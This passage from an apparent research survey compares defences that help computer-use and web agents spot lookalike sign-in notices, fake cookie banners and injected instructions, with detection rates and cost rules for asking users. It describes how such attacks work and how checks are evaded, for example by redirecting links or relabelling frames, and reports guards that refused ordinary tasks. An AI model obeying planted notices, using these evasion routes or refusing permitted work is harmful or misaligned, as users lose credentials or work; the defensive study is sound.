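| GPT-5.1 Instant | 86% | 25% | 1.8 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 77% | 7% | 2.2 | +0.38 |

GPT-5.1 Instant catches the most stray actions, but mainly because it flags more actions overall. GPT-5.1 Thinking is better at telling stray actions from proper ones and raises about a quarter as many false alarms. An older method called InferAct, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged 96% of stray actions but also 81% of proper ones.

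Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model than any in the table, which may account for much of the interruption rate of 43 in 60 runs. False alarms also add up over a browser-use run, which could last up to eight steps. A detector that wrongly flagged 12% of proper actions, independently at each step, would interrupt about 65% of eight-step runs, close to the 72% observed. This accumulation does not explain the much lower rate for the computer-use agent, whose runs could last up to twelve steps. The two agents' pages differed in size and layout, and Zhang and colleagues warn against attributing differences to the type of agent alone.

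In AdaptiveVPI, the first alarm ended the run, so all 43 alarms led to abandoned tasks. In Ning and colleagues' own live tests, DeAction ran on GPT-5.1 Instant and flagged 16% of steps, some of them correctly, and the agents then corrected 78% of the flagged actions. Success on ordinary desktop tasks fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42.9% to 40.7%, but rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's computer-use model and from 39.0% to 39.6% for OpenCUA-72B. Attack success fell from 32–60% to 2–6%, although these attacks used planted instructions, not lookalike notices.

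The checks still slowed users down, taking about 7 of the 28 seconds in an average step, whether or not there was an alarm.

Another guard, MirrorGuard, rewrites an agent's reasoning when it detects a risk. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* reports that attacks succeeded on 16% of its 300 tasks when MirrorGuard protected the small agent EvoCUA-8B, compared with 95% when the agent had only a safety warning in its instructions. But MirrorGuard also refused 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks, so part of its protection came from refusing tasks in general.

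### Retraining a detector on lookalike notices

WARD is a detector that inspects both the screenshot and the text of a page. Its developers, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), report in *WARD* that it reduced successful attacks on VPI-Bench to zero. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, it did equally well on that benchmark's explicit pop-ups but stopped almost none of the attacks in AdaptiveVPI, which use lookalike notices. Its rate of false alarms on harmless pop-ups was about 1% or less on both benchmarks, so it failed because it could barely distinguish the lookalike notices from harmless ones, not because it had become less likely to flag pop-ups in general.

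Zhang and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter version of WARD further on their own attack pages. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations.

| | Original WARD-2B | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromise, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms on matching genuine notices, computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
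| False alarms on matching genuine notices, browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |
| False alarms on harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups, browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |

The retrained detector stops every attack in the first two rows, but the other rows show that it would also reject between two-fifths and three-quarters of genuine notices. Much of the improvement therefore came from a lower threshold for flagging pop-ups as hostile. The detector also became more likely to flag pop-ups from a benchmark it had not trained on.

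A lower threshold cannot fully explain the retrained version's results. The original WARD prevented fewer than 3% of the compromises that would have occurred with no defence, and it flagged 1.1% of genuine notices. A detector that can hardly tell attacks from genuine notices has to flag nearly every genuine notice to stop every attack. The retrained version stopped every attack while accepting 61% of genuine notices for the computer-use agent and 23% for the browser-use agent. It must therefore have become better at telling the two apart, with a larger improvement for the computer-use agent.

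The size of the improvement is uncertain because d′ cannot be calculated exactly from the figures. The detector had several chances to stop each attack, including on the attacker's sign-in page, so it may have recognised that page rather than the notice that led there. The 0% also comes from the default pages, and the detector trained on the benchmark's attack pages, so that figure is weak evidence about notices it has never seen.

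Retraining the computer-use agent prevented about 91 compromises per 100 attacks but added about 38 false alarms per 100 genuine notices. If one notice in 1,000 is hostile, retraining is worthwhile only if a compromise does more than about 410 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the browser-use agent, the threshold is about 870 times. A ratio of 2,880, such as that between the harm of a stolen password and that of a ten-second question to the user, exceeds both thresholds.

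### Few alarms on ordinary tasks

A detector can do very well in daily use and still fail on lookalike notices. Cao, Chen and colleagues compared WARD with WebAgentGuard, an earlier detector by an overlapping group of researchers. They used 802 harmless tasks from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. They ran the tasks with agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, and the ranges below cover all three.

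| Detector | Steps wrongly flagged | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 5.1–7.2% | 5.9–9.0% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 11.6–13.6% | 7.9–11.5% |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.20–0.35% | 0.25–0.37% |
| WARD-2B | 0.22–0.25% | 0.25–0.38% |

The tasks averaged between nine and ten steps. With the GPT-4o agent, WebAgentGuard-8B wrongly flagged 13.1% of steps. If false alarms were independent, about 74% of tasks would have at least one, but only 7.9% of tasks were lost. False alarms probably clustered in certain tasks, and tasks that the agent would have failed anyway don't count as lost.

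How the two groups built their training data may explain the difference between the detectors. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, had GPT-5 write web pages and made the hostile examples by inserting unrelated instructions at random places. Their harmless examples were the same kind of page with nothing inserted. A detector can score well on such data by flagging any text that reads like an out-of-place instruction, but real sites contain plenty of such text, for example in help pages and tutorials.

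Cao, Chen and colleagues trained WARD on about 178,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Many of the harmless ones had an added banner, pop-up or message that suited the page and contained no malicious request. This taught WARD not to flag ordinary notices, which would explain its very low false alarm rate. It could also explain why WARD failed on AdaptiveVPI, where the hostile notices are worded like the ordinary ones it had learned to accept.

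Further training against new attacks would not necessarily have exposed this weakness. WARD's training included several rounds of this, but kept only candidates that a checking model accepted as valid malicious injections. A plain request to sign in might well have failed that check. The resulting detector is robust against text that is visibly hostile, but the text of AdaptiveVPI's attacks does not reveal their hostile purpose.

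Both detectors also seem to discard link destinations, which would have shown whether a sign-in notice was fake. Chen and colleagues remove the attributes of page elements, where link destinations are stored, because agents do not see these attributes and they make the input longer. Cao, Chen and colleagues keep only a page's text and element names, which would usually exclude link destinations too. This loses little when the attack is a planted instruction, but it may remove the only difference between a copied sign-in notice and the original.

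The ordinary tasks in WebArena could not reveal any of this because they contain few notices that resemble an attack. A detector can accept nearly everything in them without making hard distinctions. AdaptiveVPI's cookie banners have the same limitation, and the original WARD raised no alarms on those either.

### Larger models as detectors

General-purpose models can also act as detectors. Cao, Chen and colleagues asked several to judge pages from WARD-Test, a set of pages on sites that WARD had not seen in training. The reported accuracy and recall fit a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages, which gives these rates:

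| Detector | Hostile pages flagged | Harmless pages flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 5.1% | 3.0 | +0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 6.8% | 3.3 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.4% | 16.5% | 2.9 | −0.49 |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 85.2% | 1.3% | 3.3 | +0.60 |
| WARD-2B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 5.0 | −0.24 |

The first four detectors are about equally good as measured by d′, and they differ mostly in how readily they flag a page. WARD is clearly better on this test, but it had an advantage because the same process produced the test pages and its training data. If one page in 1,000 were hostile, even WARD's 1.3% false-alarm rate would mean about 13 false alarms for each hostile page.

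These thresholds do not carry over to other pages. The same researchers ran the models on a pop-up test based on the 2024 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most suspicious of the large models on WARD-Test, flagged only 0.4% of the harmless pages in the pop-up test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarm rate rose from 6.8% on WARD-Test to 17.4%. Both caught more than 99% of the attacks. A developer who wanted the model with fewer false alarms would pick Gemini based on WARD-Test but Claude based on the pop-up test. Neither test includes matched pairs of genuine and copied sign-in notices.

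## Reducing both errors: better evidence, task-aware judgement and asking the user

An agent that simply becomes more suspicious moves along its ROC curve, missing fewer attacks but rejecting more genuine dialogs. Reducing both errors requires a higher d′, which gives the agent a better curve. If Agent A's d′ rose from 1.68 to 3 and c stayed at 0, it would catch 93% of attacks instead of 80% and flag 7% of legitimate dialogs instead of 20%. Better evidence can raise d′, and so can better judgement of the evidence the agent already has. Asking the user doesn't change the agent's own curve, but it can prevent some of the agent's most serious mistakes.

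### Evidence from outside the screenshot

When an attacker has copied a session notice exactly, the screenshot has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds of an attack stay at the base rate. The agent then has to treat all such notices the same way, and how it should treat them depends on how much harm a missed attack would do compared with a false suspicion.

When other cues are inconclusive, the agent can check where the button leads. Suppose that 98% of planted notices lead to a domain the user has never signed in to, and that 5% of genuine ones do too, because some shops use an outside sign-in service. This clue alone gives a d′ of 3.7. If one notice in 1,000 is hostile, an unfamiliar destination raises the probability of an attack to 1.9%, and a familiar one lowers it to about one in 47,000. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false suspicion, the agent should reject the notice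 with the unfamiliar destination and accept the one with the familiar destination.

The agent can use this clue only if its software supplies it, which the software in AdaptiveVPI did not. Anthropic has added a similar check to its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier checks whether an upload of code would go to a public, private or trusted location, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Apollo Research, a safety company, had attacked an earlier version, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about what it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for the two versions, so a lower threshold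 for flagging actions could account for some of the drop.

An agent can better judge a system dialog if it knows which program raised it. A web page can draw a convincing copy of an operating system's password prompt, but the operating system keeps a list of windows and the programs that own them. Software with access to that list could look up the dialog's owner, whereas a computer-use agent that gets only pixels has to infer it from the dialog's appearance.

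Sometimes the agent can avoid having to judge a pop-up by using a trusted route instead, such as signing in from the shop's front page. This doesn't work for a cookie banner, which the agent can answer only where it appears.

Evidence from the page itself is less reliable, because an attacker may have written it. Foerster and colleagues compared the screenshot with the page's underlying structure to catch fake cookie pop-ups inside advertisements. This worked for static Google banners, where the structure labelled the frame as an advertisement, but failed for interactive banners, where the attacker could replace that frame with one labelled as a cookie notice. Attackers could also get past a check of a link's destination by routing the link through a harmless site first. A second model used to check for fakes struggled to tell them from real cookie banners without disrupting ordinary tasks.

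Withholding some evidence can help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has read. Adding that material made the classifier worse at catching actions beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic suspects that the agent's account of its behaviour influenced the verdict. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

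### Judging whether an instruction serves the task

Many detectors treat any instruction in outside content as an attack, even one that helps with the user's task. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) gives the example of a grammar tool that advises a writing agent to "use active voice for clarity". Its detector therefore sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that serve it, and text without instructions. It does this using the model's attention, internal weights that measure how strongly each part of the input draws on the others. Text that conflicts with the user's request tends to draw on that request more weakly.

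On Jia and colleagues' own benchmark, the better of two versions missed 2–3% of attacks in tool outputs and flagged about 1% of harmless outputs. On a rule-following test from another group, it missed 4–10% and flagged 1–6%.

In *Send a SCOUT First*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of this kind on their own data, but it did much worse, missing 44% of attacks and flagging 20% of harmless inputs (a d′ of only about 1.0). However, it flagged just 11% of the harmless inputs whose instructions served the task, a smaller share than any of the seven other small detectors they tested. Separating helpful instructions from hostile ones seems to reduce the false alarms that Jia and colleagues wanted to prevent.

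This distinction helps much less with the session notice. "Sign in again" serves the user's task whether the notice is real or fake, so a detector that checks only for conflict with the task will probably accept both. DeAction had the same difficulty with sign-in pop-ups. AlignSentinel handles only text so far.

### Blocking only the attacks that would work

A model often reads an injected instruction and carries on with its task. Rejecting the whole input in such cases deprives the user of a result without preventing any harm. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a defence that tries to block only the injections that would succeed. Before the model writes anything, BASIS measures how the model's attention divides between the developer's instructions and the outside text. One simple classifier uses these measurements to estimate how likely the text is to contain an injection,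 and another estimates how likely the model is to obey it. BASIS blocks the input only when both estimates are high.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged whether texts were positive or negative in tone. Qin and colleagues tried 500 attacks against each of six versions of the prompt. Other detectors blocked 86–100% of the attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, while BASIS blocked 0–12.4%. At most 3.8% of all attacks got past BASIS and succeeded.

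That last figure makes BASIS look safer than it is, because most of the attacks would have failed without any defence. With one prompt, only 43 of the 500 would have succeeded, and BASIS let 9 of those through (21%). With the prompt that resisted attacks least, 265 would have succeeded, and BASIS let 19 of those through (about 7%).

The needless rejections here differ from false suspicion of a genuine dialog because these inputs did contain attacks. They still matter because an attacker could use them to stop an agent's work with an injection that the agent would have ignored. However, Qin and colleagues tested text tasks on open models, and a screen agent would need a way to make the same prediction from images. BASIS also requires access to the model's internal attention, which customers of a commercial model do not usually have.

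### Training on hazards with a safe way past them

Training can also teach an agent what to do instead of refusing. Hermon and colleagues had already retrained a model to process suspicious text as text, which recovered lost content without increasing hijacking. *Beyond Task Completion*, from September 2026, applies a related idea to computer-use agents. Its training method, SCOPE, adds a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or a copy of a website, to an ordinary task without changing the user's goal or the test for completing it. The agent learns from demonstrations that avoid the hazard and finish the task.

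The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary tasks, 460 of getting past hazards safely and 81 of refusing. They then compared different mixtures with the same number of training steps. They measured ordinary ability on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, and safety on the tasks from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*.

| Training demonstrations | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
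|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe ways past hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Replacing the hazard demonstrations with more refusals left attack avoidance about the same but cut task success from 49.7% to 43.2%. This fits the idea that an agent that knows a safe way to continue has less need to give up. But the hazard demonstrations also show the agent completing tasks, so part of their benefit may come from extra practice. The demonstrations did little for safety by themselves, and most of the safety improvement came from the 81 refusals.

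Neither column measures how often agents misjudge dialogs. An agent "avoids" an attack if it continues safely, refuses or fails. The ordinary tasks do not test whether it accepts genuine dialogs that resemble the hazards.

### When to refer a case

Even a good judge will have doubtful cases, and the agent can refer these to the user. Suppose that a question costs R and the user always answers correctly. As before, accepting a notice that is hostile with probability q costs q·C_M on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − q)·C_F. The agent should ask when R is lower than both:

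R < q·C_M and R < (1 − q)·C_F

This is the same as asking whenever q is between R/C_M and 1 − R/C_F.

Suppose again that a stolen password would take eight hours (28,800 seconds) to clean up, and that wrongly rejecting a genuine session notice wastes ten minutes (600 seconds). If the agent could not ask, it should reject the notice once q exceeded 2%. Now suppose the agent puts q at 1% and the user is at the desk, where a question takes ten seconds. Accepting the notice would lose 288 seconds on average and rejecting it 594, so the agent should ask. With these figures, it should ask whenever q is between 0.035% and 98.3%.

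That range depends heavily on R. If the user is in a meeting and a question holds up the work for five minutes, the agent should ask only when q is between 1% and 50%. If the user has gone to bed and the answer would take eight hours, the agent should never ask, because a wrong rejection wastes only ten minutes.

### Referring to a slower judge

The reviewer can also be a more expensive model. SCOUT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, combines several small detectors with GPT-4o as the reviewer. For each input, SCOUT finds similar past examples, and a small model predicts which detectors will be right. SCOUT runs those detectors and takes a vote, giving more weight to the ones that did well on similar inputs. If the majority is too small and the small model predicts that GPT-4o will judge the input correctly, SCOUT sends it to GPT-4o.

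The operator sets how large the majority must be. A higher setting sends more inputs to GPT-4o. These are the results on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs:

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless inputs passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT, 55% majority needed | 89.4% | 79.5% | 87 s |
| SCOUT, 75% majority needed | 92.5% | 87.2% | 222 s |
| SCOUT, 87.5% majority needed | 93.7% | 92.8% | 395 s |
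| GPT-4o on every input | 88.2% | 97.9% | 656 s |

Referring more cases reduced both errors, and d′ rose from 2.1 to 3.0 across the three SCOUT settings. At the highest setting, SCOUT missed 46% fewer attacks than GPT-4o alone and took 40% less time. But GPT-4o alone was slightly better at telling attacks from harmless inputs, with a d′ of 3.2. SCOUT caught more attacks because it flagged inputs more readily, so its real advantage on this test was speed. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, SCOUT's extra false alarms would be worth accepting only if a missed attack did at least about 930 times as much harm as a false alarm.

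The results differed on other tests. On BIPIA, SCOUT blocked more attacks than GPT-4o (97.4% against 95.6%) and passed more harmless inputs (96.8% against 83.2%), in less than a fifth of the time. On IHEval, it passed more harmless inputs but missed 13.8% of attacks, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o. All these tests used text, and Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who target the referral step.

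SCOUT's rule also differs from the cost rule by treating a clear majority for "harmless" the same as an equally clear majority for "attack". When a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, the agent should refer many cases that look mostly harmless and far fewer that look mostly hostile.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a simpler form of referral. A fast first stage leans toward blocking, and a second stage reasons more carefully about the actions the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The second stage could not reduce misses because it never reviews actions that the first stage allows. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, although the dangerous set had only 52 actions.

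Auto mode also makes each false alarm less disruptive, since it usually leads to one retry instead of ending the whole task. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The user hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### Approval by habit

The referral rule assumed a user who always answers correctly, but people may approve prompts out of habit. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 7–23% of the malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. They also clicked through 70% of the warnings Chrome showed when it could not verify a site's identity. Badly configured sites often trigger these warnings, and ignoring a false warning is not a mistake, so the 70% is not a miss rate. Still, users dismissed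 the most common type of identity warning faster and more often than the rarer types, as one would expect if people tire of warnings.

Habit doesn't always lead users to approve. Google's *Permissions request chip* reports that Windows users allowed about 7% of Chrome's notification requests, blocked 9%, and dismissed or ignored 83%. If an agent treats silence as a refusal, an inattentive user will therefore cause false suspicion more often than missed attacks. Quick answers can also be thoughtful. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) surveyed 25,706 Chrome users, and most gave a rational reason for their decision.

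The evidence from coding agents is more worrying. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and auto mode is very large, even considering that the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

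*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of real accidents in which agents mishandled files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action went through without a prompt because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing the command to run a script but not what the script would do.

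A careless reviewer changes the sum. If the user approves a share m of attacks and rejects a share f of genuine notices, the average cost of a referral becomes

R + q·m·C_M + (1 − q)·f·C_F

This narrows the range in which the agent should ask the user at the desk, assuming the same losses as before. The table uses 3%, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject, as a rough value for f.

| Reviewer | Ask when q is between |
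|---|---|
| Always right | 0.035% and 98.3% |
| Catches 13.6% of attacks, rejects 3% of genuine notices | 0.7% and 2.2% |
| Catches 5% of attacks, rejects 3% of genuine notices | 1.9% and 2.0% |

At a q of 1%, asking the second reviewer loses 277 seconds on average, barely less than accepting the notice. Asking the third loses 301 seconds, more than accepting it. When an attack is likely, asking a careless reviewer is far worse than rejecting the notice. At a q of 20%, rejecting it would lose 480 seconds, while asking the second reviewer would lose about 5,000. The testers were judging commands, and people might do better or worse with sign-in notices. But an agent that asks about everything could easily tire its user into reviewing as poorly as the third reviewer.

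Asking users less often should help, and so should asking better questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests, although many of these rejections probably concern preferences rather than danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A question that only repeats "Your session has expired. Sign in again?" gives the user the same ambiguous evidence the agent had. The question would be more useful if it included the button's destination and the fact that the agent signed in two minutes ago, much as highlighting the sender's address helped people judge emails.

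### Strict for passwords, loose for cookie banners

The values of C_M and C_F depend on the action, so the threshold should too. In the session example, the agent should reject a notice that asks for a password once the probability of an attack passes 2%. If clicking a fake cookie banner would waste a minute and refusing a genuine one would waste 20 seconds, the threshold for the banner is 25%. An agent that estimates a 10% chance of an attack in either case should click the cookie button but not type the password.

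Developers already build rules of this kind. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Claude Code lets its agent read files and edit those in the project without review, since the user can reverse the edits. But its auto mode classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside location, however good the reason seems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should get stronger warnings or a second confirmation.

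Attackers can exploit a loose threshold by imitating the dialogs it covers. Foerster and colleagues' fake cookie pop-ups worked partly because dealing with cookie banners is a routine early step on many sites, so an attacker can predict that the agent will look for one. The click then took the agent to a site the attacker chose. If that site asks for a password, the strict threshold still applies and the agent has another chance to notice the attack. The agent has no such chance if the click itself starts a download or grants a permission. Some attackers need only the visit, such as an advertiser that wants to steer shopping agents to its own products.

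The agent's software should therefore choose the threshold based on what a click would do rather than how the button looks. An "Accept cookies" button that only closes a banner can have the loose threshold, but one that opens another site or starts a download should get the stricter one for that action. This requires the software to determine what the button does before the agent clicks it.
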